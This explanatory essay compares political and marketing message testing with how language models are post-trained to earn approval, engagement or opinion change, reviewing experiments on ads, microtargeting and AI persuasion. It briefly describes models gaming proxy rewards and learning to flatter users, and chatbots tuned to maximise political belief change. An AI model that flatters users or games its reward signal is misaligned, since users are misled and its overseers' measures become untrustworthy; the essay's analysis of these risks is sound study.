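# Message testing in politics and business as a precedent for AI systems trained to persuade or please

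## What a message-testing pipeline is and why it is compared with AI training

Message testing means writing several versions of a message, showing each to a randomly chosen group of people, and comparing their responses. Marketers call such an experiment an A/B test, after the two versions in the simplest design. Political campaigns use message tests to choose fundraising emails and television advertisements. Search engines, shops and social networks use them to choose headlines, page layouts and much else.

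Companies that build language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve them in a similar way. The model writes several answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because of this similarity, some writers treat two decades of message testing as a preview of what AI systems will do to their users. Fung and Lessig raised an early version of this worry in *How AI could take over elections and undermine democracy* (2023). They imagined "Clogger", a campaign machine whose only objective is to get its client elected. They wrote that Clogger would try to change how people vote, unlike existing social media software, which tries to keep people on a site.

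### The five steps, with one email

In a message-testing pipeline, a team writes variants of a message, assigns them to recipients at random, and measures how each performs on a chosen metric. The team then keeps the winner, sends it more widely, and repeats the process.

Dana Reyes is running for Congress, and her campaign has email addresses for 400,000 supporters. Her staff want donations before a reporting deadline, so they write four drafts of an email. Draft A makes an argument about hospital closures. Draft B is three plain sentences under the subject line "we're behind". Draft C thanks people for earlier gifts, and draft D counts down the hours to midnight.

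A computer then picks 40,000 addresses at random and randomly divides them into four groups of 10,000, one for each draft. This is called random assignment, because chance alone decides who sees which version. The groups are therefore similar on average in income, loyalty and everything else, so a gap in donations between them must come from the drafts or from luck. Comparisons without random assignment can mislead badly. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who see more error messages cancel less often, because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay.

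The metric is the number the campaign is trying to raise, in this case donations within 24 hours. Draft A brings in 60, B 85, C 52 and D 71. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between B and C, but it could explain the gap between B and D, since two equally good drafts would differ by that much about one time in four. The campaign has to send something, so it picks B and sends it to the remaining 360,000 addresses. If its rate holds, B will bring in about 3,060 donations, where A would have brought in 2,160. The next morning the writers start again, and several of the new drafts are short and gloomy, though nobody at the campaign decided that Reyes should sound that way.

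### From coupons to testing firms

Advertisers tested messages long before they had the statistics to interpret the results. Claude Hopkins, an American advertising pioneer, used promotional coupons to see which campaigns worked, but according to Wikipedia's *A/B testing* he had no method for telling a real difference from chance. That method grew out of Ronald Fisher's farm experiments. *A Refresher on A/B Testing* traces its spread to clinical trials in the early 1950s, to direct mail in the 1960s and 1970s, when marketers compared a postcard with a letter, and to the web in the 1990s. The web made tests easy to run. In 2012 a developer at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested a longer headline for advertisements, an idea that had sat in a queue for more than six months. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.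 They add that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. The standing argument for testing is that people in the business are poor judges of their own ideas, as this low success rate suggests.

Political campaigns had long relied on intuition and on focus groups, in which a handful of voters discuss an advertisement with a moderator. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither reliably shows what an advertisement causes people to do. Barack Obama's 2008 email team already focused on testing, and his 2012 team made it a daily routine. *Email Testing* (Sutton, 2013) describes how the 2012 team tested four to six drafts, with three subject lines for each, and chose a separate winner for each segment of the list, such as past donors or people who had never given. Bloomberg Businessweek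 (2012) reported after the election that the subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 other variants and raised more than $2.6 million, and that staff who bet on the results usually bet wrong. Winning tricks also became less effective over time, so the team had to retest. The campaign's email director told Sutton that a test sometimes added 5% or 10%, so testing did not produce all of the $690 million that Obama raised online, mostly through email, though people sometimes credit it with that sum.

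Campaigns can now buy the whole pipeline from outside firms. One of them, Swayable, shows advertisements to randomly chosen survey respondents and measures the effect on their opinions, whereas the Obama email team measured the money raised. Hewitt and colleagues, who analyzed Swayable's archive of tests, report that Democratic-side groups hired the firm in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters rated toss-ups in 2022, and in every toss-up Senate race of 2020 and 2022. Grow Progress, a competitor, advertises results in as little as 24 hours. Future Forward, the largest political spending group of the 2024 election, tested thousands of messages and advertisements, ranked them and approved only the best, according to a New York Times account that Political Wire (2024) excerpted.

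### How a language model is post-trained

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At this stage it continues text fluently but answers questions badly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in an internet gambling law. A model that had gone through further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. This further training is called post-training, and it includes everything after the initial training on text that shapes how the model behaves.

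Post-training usually begins by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. The next stage is a loop of scoring and adjustment, repeated over a great many prompts. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of the first chapter of their novel. During training, the model writes four answers to that request: one lists the chapter's faults, one gushes, one praises it and names a single weakness, and one asks to see more. Each answer gets a score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which developers adjust the model to give answers like the high scorers more often and answers like the low scorers less often. They do this by making small changes to the model's internal numbers.

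People could supply every score, but that would cost too much, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. So developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the metric for a piece of text. In the common version, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and training adjusts those numbers until they predict the raters' choices by the formula

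P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by one point, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Once the reward model predicts well enough, it can score millions of answers without anyone reading them.

The reward model's scores are guesses about what raters would choose, and the raters' choices are themselves a stand-in for good answers. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning a metric that developers use in place of the outcome they want because they can measure it. With enough training pressure, a model will find ways to raise the score without giving better answers. Developers therefore usually penalize it for straying far from the model they started with. In commercial systems, according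 to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers also keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

### Where the two loops match

| Step | The Reyes email | Post-training a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Write variants | Staff write four drafts | The model writes several answers to one prompt |
| Assign at random | A lottery decides who gets which draft | No close counterpart during training; companies assign users at random when they test a finished version |
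| Measure a metric | Donations within 24 hours | Raters' choices, users' reactions, or a reward model's prediction of either |
| Keep the winner | Draft B | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely |
| Spread it and repeat | B goes to 360,000 people, and new drafts follow | The new version goes to all users, whose reactions can feed the next round |

Message testing and AI training differ most in random assignment. The same rater or reward model can judge all four answers to the novelist, so there is no need to divide people into comparable groups. Later, before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of real users and compares the results.

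"Keep the winner" also means something different in each column. The Reyes campaign keeps the winning text, but training makes the model more likely to write in the winning way, even for requests that nobody scored. If gushing about first chapters earns high scores, the model may also gush about business plans. In that respect, the model is more like the staff who wrote draft B than like the draft, because the staff also came away with a feeling for what wins.

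Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp, combines message testing with AI training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. In each cycle, the team collected conversations, trained reward models on them, and trained a new chat model against those rewards. After the public launch, it also compared each new model with a baseline on randomly sampled users for seven days. Seven of the eight models released this way raised engagement, the best of them by 8.8% on the company's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth. The process resembles the Obama campaign's email testing, except in its scale and its use of software to write the messages.

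### Engagement, approval and change of opinion

Both loops will raise whatever metric their owners choose, and arguments about AI persuasion often slide between three of them.

Engagement is what users do with content or a chatbot, such as clicking, sharing, replying and coming back. For instance, Nie and colleagues tracked whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Donations also count as engagement, because giving is something a reader does and most people on Dana Reyes's list supported her before the email arrived.

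Approval is what users or raters say they like, whether by giving a thumbs-up or picking one of two answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would earn a heart emoji from users. The chatbot version they trained most heavily on this signal received 28% more hearts in a live test.

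Change of opinion is the difference in views between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. It is the hardest of the three to measure because it takes a survey and a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, across three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, who rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot. The team trained a reward model on such conversations to predict belief change. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasion effect of openly available models.

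One message can do well on one of these targets and badly on the others. A reader may forward an email because it is infuriating, rate it poorly when asked, and still vote as planned. The available data suggest that the targets overlap only in part. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This link between approval and engagement is modest and only a correlation. Clicks may also differ from stated preferences. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked a small language model which of two headlines it would click on, and its answers matched readers' real clicks 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It favored headlines phrased as questions, which in fact lower clicks. After training on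 the results of past headline tests, the same model reached 86.5%. Jung and An did not ask human readers what they prefer, so the gap between people's stated preferences and their clicks could be smaller.

Companies mix different targets for practical reasons. Nie and colleagues wanted engagement, but data on users' behavior was too noisy, so they took their main reward from paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they seemed. OpenAI's tests before a launch combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and its training rewards also cover correctness and safety. A report that a model "optimizes for users" could therefore refer to any of these targets, and evidence that a chatbot gets more hearts from users doesn't show that it can change how people vote.

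### The three claims

People who cite message testing as a warning about AI make three claims, each of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The first claim is that testing made messages more effective. Fundraising results support this, but they concern donations from existing supporters, and much of the enthusiasm for testing comes from firms that sell tests. A fair check would compare the message that won the test with the one the campaign would otherwise have sent, and would measure the effects on donations and opinion separately.

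The second claim is that testing harmed public life by making people more hostile to the other party, less trusting, or worse informed. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because a campaign can raise 10% more money without making anyone angrier. Politics and the media also changed in many other ways while campaigns were learning to test, so evidence of harm has to separate the effects of testing from those of the other changes.

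The third claim is that the same would follow for language models. Whether it would depends on how closely the two loops match and on which target a developer trains for. A chatbot tuned for return visits has more in common with a headline test than with a Swayable survey. The precedent could also understate the effect, because an email can't answer a doubtful reader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models changed more minds in conversation than with a written message.

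## How a test finds the more persuasive message, and how much it gains

The archive of the testing firm Swayable is the best public evidence on how much one political advertisement outperforms another. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed all 146 experiments that the firm ran on candidate videos for the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Including every test matters because campaigns keep most of their experiments private, and the few they release may be the flattering ones. All the videos promoted Democrats or attacked Republicans, so they provide no evidence on Republican advertising.

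### What the Swayable archive shows

For each experiment, Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned them to watch one of the client's ads or a placebo, a public service video on a subject such as texting while driving. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues converted the answers to a 100-point scale and compared those of each ad's viewers with the placebo group's.

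The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020, it moved them by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and by 0.8 points in the presidential race.

Some ads did better than others, partly by luck, as with the Reyes emails. Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much the results would vary by luck alone and treated the remaining variation as real. The standard deviation of the real differences, a measure of how far a typical ad is from the average, was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the 2020 downballot races and 0.3 in the presidential race. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the article's text, which gives 1.5 for 2018. These numbers are small, but on average they are half as large as the effects themselves, so an ad one standard deviation above the average is about 50% more persuasive than the average ad.

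Some estimates of the spread are more reliable than others. For the 2020 downballot races, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so the data can't quite rule out that all those ads were equally effective. For 2018, the estimate of the spread is more reliable than the estimate of the average effect. People in the placebo group chose "no opinion" more often than people who had watched an ad, and the analysis drops those answers. That could shift every ad's estimated effect up or down together, but it should not change the differences between ads.

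### Predicting the winner

Hewitt and colleagues found almost no ad features that consistently went with larger persuasive effects, so campaigns have little to copy in place of testing. They had research assistants code each video for the things that scholars and consultants think matter, such as tone, emotion, the kind of person speaking, the use of facts and the production quality. Of 39 possible links between a feature and an ad's effect, only one was statistically significant in the same direction across elections. "Pushier" ads did more to improve viewers' ratings of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they were not consistently better at changing vote choice. The assistants also rarely agreed on which ads were pushy.

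The main features together accounted for up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice in one set of races and none of it in another. Even the stronger pattern would have been of little use to a campaign, because the researchers found it afterwards, and features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020.

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, found that political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people. The researchers collected 172 short texts that political professionals had used to argue about 21 issues, from student debt to border security. One, from a group that wants to legalize marijuana, cited a poll showing that 66% of Americans agreed. The researchers measured how far each text changed opinions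 in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Of the practitioners, 91% said they worked directly on messaging, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Practitioners with long experience or expertise on the issue did not predict any better.

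These were texts about issues, whereas Swayable's clients tested videos about candidates, so the result may not transfer exactly. Professionals had also already put all 172 messages into use, and they may be better at rejecting hopeless drafts than at ranking decent ones. Still, since consultants can't spot the best ad, the one a campaign would have run without testing is probably about as good as the average of the ads it was considering. The gain from testing is the difference between that average and the winning ad.

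### The gain from keeping the best of ten

That gap depends on how much the ads differ in their true effects, how accurate the test is and how many ads the campaign tries. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the test measures each effect with a random error of standard deviation s. The test results will be more spread out than the true effects, with a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²).

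If the campaign tests K ads and keeps the one with the highest result, that result will on average lie m_K standard deviations above the mean, where m_K is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard bell curve. m_K is 0.56 for two ads, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Part of the winner's lead is luck, because an ad can come first by being good or by drawing friendly respondents. The real part is the share of the variation in test results that comes from true differences, σ²/(σ² + s²). Multiplying the lead by this share gives the expected gain:

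gain = m_K × √(σ² + s²) × σ²/(σ² + s²) = m_K × σ²/√(σ² + s²).

Suppose Dana Reyes's campaign tests ten videos, with σ = 0.5, as in the 2020 downballot races, and a test error of s = 0.5. The top result will beat the average by 1.54 × 0.71, or about 1.09 points. Half of that is luck, so the real gain is about 0.54 points. The average ad moves voting intentions by 1.2 points, so the winner moves them by about 1.74, which is 45% more. The campaign's report will show an effect of about 2.3 points because it includes the luck. Anyone who quotes winners' scores to advertise testing will therefore exaggerate its benefits, unless they test the winner again on new people.

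With the same test error, the gain differs a good deal between elections:

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation between ads | Gain from the best of ten | Gain relative to the average ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 45% |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 30% |

An error of 0.5 points is optimistic. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points among people with similar politics, which is a reasonable guess, the campaign needs 2,500 respondents per ad to get the error that low. Swayable's 2020 downballot tests averaged 348. At that size the error is about 1.3 points and the gain falls to 0.27, half the gain in the example. Uncertainty about σ matters even more. With s back at 0.5, the gain ranges from zero at the bottom of the interval that Hewitt and colleagues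 report, where the ads are all alike, to 1.1 points at the top.

Writing more drafts can reduce the expected gain if the number of respondents stays fixed. Suppose Reyes can afford 25,000 respondents. If she tests a hundred ads instead of ten, each ad gets 250 viewers, the error triples, and the expected gain drops from 0.54 points to 0.38. Software that writes drafts for almost nothing therefore doesn't make a campaign much more persuasive by itself, because somebody still has to find out which drafts work. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reward model to do the scoring for their chatbot. The same formula applies, with the reward model's error in place of the survey's.

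### Why testing favors the richer campaign

Hewitt and colleagues argue that testing increases the advantage of better-funded campaigns. They simulated a typical Senate campaign, assuming that an ad costs $15,000 to produce, each survey respondent costs $2.50, and each vote gained takes $200 of television advertising, a figure from earlier research. At those prices, producing ten ads and testing each on 2,500 people costs $212,500. That is 21% of a $1 million media budget but only about 4% of a $5 million one. The richer campaign can also buy more airtime for the winning ad.

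In the simulations, each campaign chose the number of ads and respondents that would win it the most votes. Testing gained the $1 million campaign 1,581 votes and the $5 million campaign 15,197, almost ten times as many. For ads that differ as much as those in the archive, campaigns did best by spending 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing, far more than older accounts of campaigning would suggest.

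This argument is stronger because general theories have failed. The features that make a message win change from one election to the next, so each campaign has to pay for its own tests. If enthusiasm always beat anger, or testimonials always beat statistics, a poor campaign could read the research and apply it for free.

The estimated advantage may be too large. Four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which would profit if campaigns took the advice, although the other four carried out the analysis independently. The simulations also follow one campaign at a time. If two well-funded opponents both test their ads, much of their gains will cancel out, and the main losers will be candidates who can't afford testing. Most importantly, the simulations assume that differences between ads shrink in proportion between a survey and real life. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge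 that they know of no test of this assumption.

### Tests inside advertising platforms

A campaign that can't afford thousands of survey respondents might use the testing tools that Facebook and Google offer advertisers, which show two ads to real users and report which got the better response. These tools resemble the Reyes email test but usually omit the step that made it trustworthy.

After the platform divides its users into two groups, its delivery software tries to show each group's ad to the people in that group most likely to respond to it. Each ad therefore reaches a different mix of people, and the advertiser can't see how the mixes differ. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this "divergent delivery" in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

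Reyes might test a video on hospital closures against one on student debt. Users over 60 click on either video 4% of the time, and users under 30 click on either 1% of the time, so the two videos are equally good. But the software predicts that older people will be more interested in hospitals. It shows the hospital video to three users over 60 for every one under 30, and the student debt video to three users under 30 for every one over 60. The hospital video will then get clicks from 3.25% of its viewers, and the student debt video from 1.75%. Reyes would conclude that hospitals are nearly twice as good a subject, although the difference comes entirely from which users the software showed each video to.

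Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in a test they ran on a major ad platform. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues likewise conclude in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that both companies' tools lack true random assignment. They wrote the paper because marketing researchers keep describing such tests as truly randomized.

The tests are still useful if Reyes only wants to know which video will collect more clicks on that platform, with that software choosing the audience. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) reports that Braun and Schwartz object to people presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments. A video that wins this way might do no better than the other one on television or in a mailing, where no software matches it to a receptive audience. Swayable's surveys and the Obama team's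 emails avoid the problem because the people running the tests assign messages at random.

### From the survey to the ballot

Even a properly randomized survey measures only what people say just after watching an ad. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found that this effect is already small. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, using a car insurance commercial as the placebo. The average ad moved vote intentions by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and the ads' effects differed no more than chance would explain. The Swayable archive did detect differences between ads, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race, but detecting differences that small took a collection about fifteen times larger.

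Field experiments, in which a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone, find even smaller effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing studies with nine of their own. Most of the studies tested mail, phone calls and home visits. For contact within two months of a general election, their best guess was that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, which they treat as zero. The most optimistic reading of the earlier studies was one in 175.

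They had little evidence on television and online ads, but their best guess was also zero. A later field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), on digital ads shown more than 1.1 million times, found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Hewitt and colleagues don't dispute that effects in the field are small. By their own conversion, 1.5 points in a survey corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field. A simple field experiment would need more than 100 million voters in each group to detect an effect that small, so a finding of zero can't show that television ads have no effect.

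An ad has a smaller effect outside the survey for several reasons. Survey respondents have agreed to watch the ad, answer minutes later, and hear nothing from the other side in between. Some may also guess what the researchers hope to find. A voter at home may leave the room when the ad comes on, will probably see the opponent's ad the same evening, and votes weeks later.

Much of the gain from a message fades with time. In late August 2016, canvassers from the group that worked with Kalla and Broockman talked to Ohio voters about the Senate race, and support for the Democrat rose by roughly six points. By election day the difference had vanished. In an earlier experiment, television ads for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, had an immediate effect that was gone within a week.

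Kalla and Broockman also argue that persuasion gets harder as an election approaches, because by then voters have heard both sides and can rely on party labels. In line with this, the same canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary, where everyone on the ballot was a Democrat. Survey evidence on timing is less clear. Coppock and colleagues showed some ads in several weeks and found that they worked about equally well in each. In the Swayable archive, ads improved candidates' ratings less as election day drew near, but their effect on vote choice did not decline. Inattention and forgetting probably explain more of the gap between surveys and field experiments than timing does.

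Testing can still be useful when the effect is smaller, because an ad that is 45% better than average in a survey might also be 45% better on the air. That depends on the ads keeping their order, and the ad that scores best after one minute may not be the one people remember three weeks later. Hewitt and colleagues cite two encouraging findings. In other research, the messages that did best in surveys also tended to do best at changing behavior, and when researchers retested a set of policy ads after six months, the earlier winners mostly did well again. Neither finding comes from comparing many candidate ads in a real election, which would be extremely expensive.

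If Reyes's campaign contacted all 300,000 voters in her district and persuaded one in 800, Kalla and Broockman's best guess, it would gain 375 votes. Choosing the best of ten messages would add about 170 more if the 45% improvement carried over in full, or about 85 if the survey ranking were only a rough guide to the real one, with a correlation of 0.5.

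## How audience models choose who sees which message

So far, Dana Reyes's campaign has looked for the one message that works best on average. It could also try to work out whom to contact, and whether a retired nurse and a college student should get different videos. In microtargeting, campaigns send different messages to different people based on data about them. This depends on an audience model, a statistical model that predicts how a given person will respond to a message.

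### From a voter file to a score

An American campaign starts from the voter file, a state's list of registered voters. The file shows each person's name, address and which elections they voted in, but not how they voted. In some states, such as North Carolina, it also includes party registration. A retailer starts from its customers' purchase histories.

The voter file doesn't show what people think of Reyes, so her staff phone a random sample of 5,000 of the district's 300,000 voters and ask. An analyst then fits a model that links the answers to the columns in the file. Perhaps 88% of registered Democrats over 60 who voted in the last three elections say they support her. The model uses such patterns to give everyone in the file, including the 295,000 people nobody phoned, a support score, which is their predicted chance of supporting Reyes.

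A support score helps the campaign decide whom to remind to vote. It doesn't show whom a message would change, which depends on uplift, the predicted outcome if the campaign contacts someone minus the predicted outcome if it doesn't:

uplift = P(votes for Reyes if contacted) − P(votes for Reyes if not contacted).

Suppose Reyes can afford to phone two of these four voters:

| Voter | Chance of voting for Reyes if not contacted | If contacted | Uplift (points) |
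|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who votes Democratic every time | 96% | 97% | +1 |
| Luis, a supporter who is sick of campaign calls | 80% | 77% | −3 |
| Mai, an independent whose local hospital is closing | 45% | 53% | +8 |
| Carl, who votes Republican every time | 4% | 4% | 0 |

If the campaign chooses whom to phone by support score, it calls Ruth and Luis and loses 0.02 votes on average. If it chooses by uplift, it calls Mai and Ruth and gains 0.09. Ruth is the most likely supporter, but she was almost as likely to support the campaign before the call.

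Uplift is much harder to estimate than support, because nobody can both get a call and not get it. The campaign has to run an experiment in which it phones a random half of a sample, surveys both halves afterwards, fits one model to each half and subtracts the predictions. The difference includes the errors from both models. In a group of similar voters who are evenly split on Reyes, with 500 people phoned and 500 not, the estimated uplift will typically be off by about 3.2 points. Reducing that to one point takes 5,000 people in each half, for every kind of voter the campaign wants to tell apart. Since Kalla and Broockman found near-zero effects close to an election, most of the differences in estimated uplift at that stage could easily be luck.

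Even a perfect model might target voters who favor the opponent. In *Political influence through microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir (2025) worked out mathematically whom a politician should target when messages lead voters to learn about their own preferences. With some empirically estimated parameters, the best targets were groups that favored the opponent. They offer this as a rational explanation for negative campaigning.

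### Choosing a different ad for each voter

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, measured what microtargeting adds to ordinary message testing. The work had two phases, according to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first, more than 23,000 survey participants either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it. The policies were an immigration bill (the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021) and a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which kind of person.

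The researchers then randomly assigned over 5,000 new participants to see the basic information, an ad picked at random, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model recommended for someone like them. The comparison with the best overall ad matters most, because a campaign that tests its messages already has that ad. Matching ads to a single attribute, such as party affiliation, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad. Using more attributes, up to four, added nothing further. One likely reason is that each extra attribute splits the test data into smaller groups, so chance has more influence on the model's recommendations.

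The 70% figure doesn't apply equally to every issue. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarized the paper, reports that targeting more than doubled the persuasion effect on immigration, so the advantage on basic income must have been smaller. In a further experiment where the model could also choose which issue to raise with each person, the researchers found no evidence that targeting beat a single tested ad sent to everyone, though it did beat untested ads.

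*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021), a survey experiment during the 2020 presidential election, estimated a larger effect. Among people who favored neither side and hadn't yet voted, targeted ads cut the share intending to vote for Joe Biden by 7.1 percentage points more than randomly allocated ads did. The result covers only this subgroup, and random allocation is easier to beat than showing everyone the best single ad.

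More data about each person may help when the outcome is a purchase. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how well different messages would steer shoppers toward efficient light bulbs. Using a model with twenty facts about each shopper to choose their message beat sending everyone the best single message by 0.04 on the study's scale of energy intensity. With ten facts, the gain was 0.01. A company can also keep improving such a model, because it sees who buys. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that campaigns rarely get feedback of that quality about attitudes and votes.

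### Giving a language model the voter's profile

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished videos, but a language model can write a new message for each person, which removes the cost of producing hundreds of versions. Hackenburg and Margetts tried this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 up to ten facts about each participant, including age, religion, occupation and party, and asked it to write a persuasive message without revealing that it had the information. In the study of more than 8,000 people, messages based on correct facts were no more persuasive than GPT-4's best untargeted message. People aged 46 or older responded more to targeting than younger people did, but the study compared many subgroups, so one such difference could easily arise by chance.

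*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) added conversation to the comparison. The researchers ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. They registered their predictions before collecting data so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and views, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own doubts. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

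The generic message, the tailored message and the debate all moved attitudes by similar amounts, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The team had expected the interview to do best and the generic message to do worst. On average, the treatments shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. People who moved toward the other side's position usually didn't come to see its supporters as more reasonable or worthy of respect.

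These experiments rule out a large benefit from tailoring but not a modest one. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, tailoring could increase that effect by nearly half and the experiments might still miss it. The far larger British study by Hackenburg and Tappin's team found a small gain from personalization. It also found an advantage for conversation, which Argyle's experiments did not, perhaps because their debates were short.

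*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result, that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched ones. The 1,788 participants were spread over seven sub-studies, about 255 in each, so the estimates are less precise than those of the larger experiments.

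A difference in method could also explain why Tappin's team found a clear gain and the GPT-4 experiments didn't. Tappin's model had learned from data which ads worked on which people, while GPT-4 had to guess from a profile alone what would appeal to, for example, a 50-year-old Methodist electrician. Political professionals are bad at such guesses. Stafford suggests in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. A language model may have a similar problem, which a longer profile won't fix.

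### Personality targeting and Cambridge Analytica

The best-known form of microtargeting targets people by personality. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that software could predict people's traits from the pages they "like" on Facebook. In a 2017 test on Facebook, Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues found that ads matched to users' personalities got more clicks and purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

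Eckles and two colleagues replied that the groups in these experiments were not random, because Facebook's software decided which members of each target audience saw which ad. This is the "divergent delivery" that Braun and Schwartz later found in platforms' A/B tests. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025) describes one way to avoid it, which is to assign whole geographical districts to different ads.

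In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky had participants rate political ads that matched their personality to varying degrees, without using Facebook's software. Participants rated better-matched ads as slightly more persuasive in all four studies. The paper estimates that matching persuades 2,490 extra people for every 100,000 who see a matched ad. This figure counts anyone whose rating of the ad's persuasiveness crosses the midpoint of a five-point scale, so it measures approval of the ad rather than change of opinion.

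The British firm Cambridge Analytica made personality targeting famous. It worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and used Facebook data to target voters. Claims about its power came largely from its own marketing and from a former employee, Christopher Wylie, who described a psychological weapon in a 2018 interview with the *Guardian*. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* repeats the claim that the firm profiled 230 million Americans. Britain's data protection regulator investigated the firm and concluded in 2020 that it mostly used standard methods and commonly available technology, and that it may have exaggerated how much data it held. The firm did misuse personal data, but it never published a randomized test of its ads, and the small effects found in later research make it unlikely that personality profiles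 decided the election.

### How the platform adds targeting of its own

Even an advertiser who wants to reach everyone may not be able to. When a Facebook user is about to see an ad, the company holds an automatic auction among the advertisers trying to reach that person. The software considers both the size of each bid and how likely it predicts the user is to respond to the ad. An ad that seems a good match can therefore beat a higher bid, and advertisers have to pay more to reach people for whom their ad seems a poor match.

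Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, measured how Facebook's ad delivery affects who sees political ads by spending about $13,700 on ads of their own. They ran copies of ads for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, plus a neutral ad encouraging people to vote, with the same budget, timing and target audience. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the party of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. To infer viewers' party from their region, the team uploaded lists of registered Democrats from one half of North Carolina and registered Republicans from the other half, then repeated the test with the halves swapped.

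About 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 39% for the Trump ad and 47% for the neutral one. It also cost more to show an ad to people the software was less likely to choose for it. On the first day of another test, reaching conservatives cost $15.39 per thousand views for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad.

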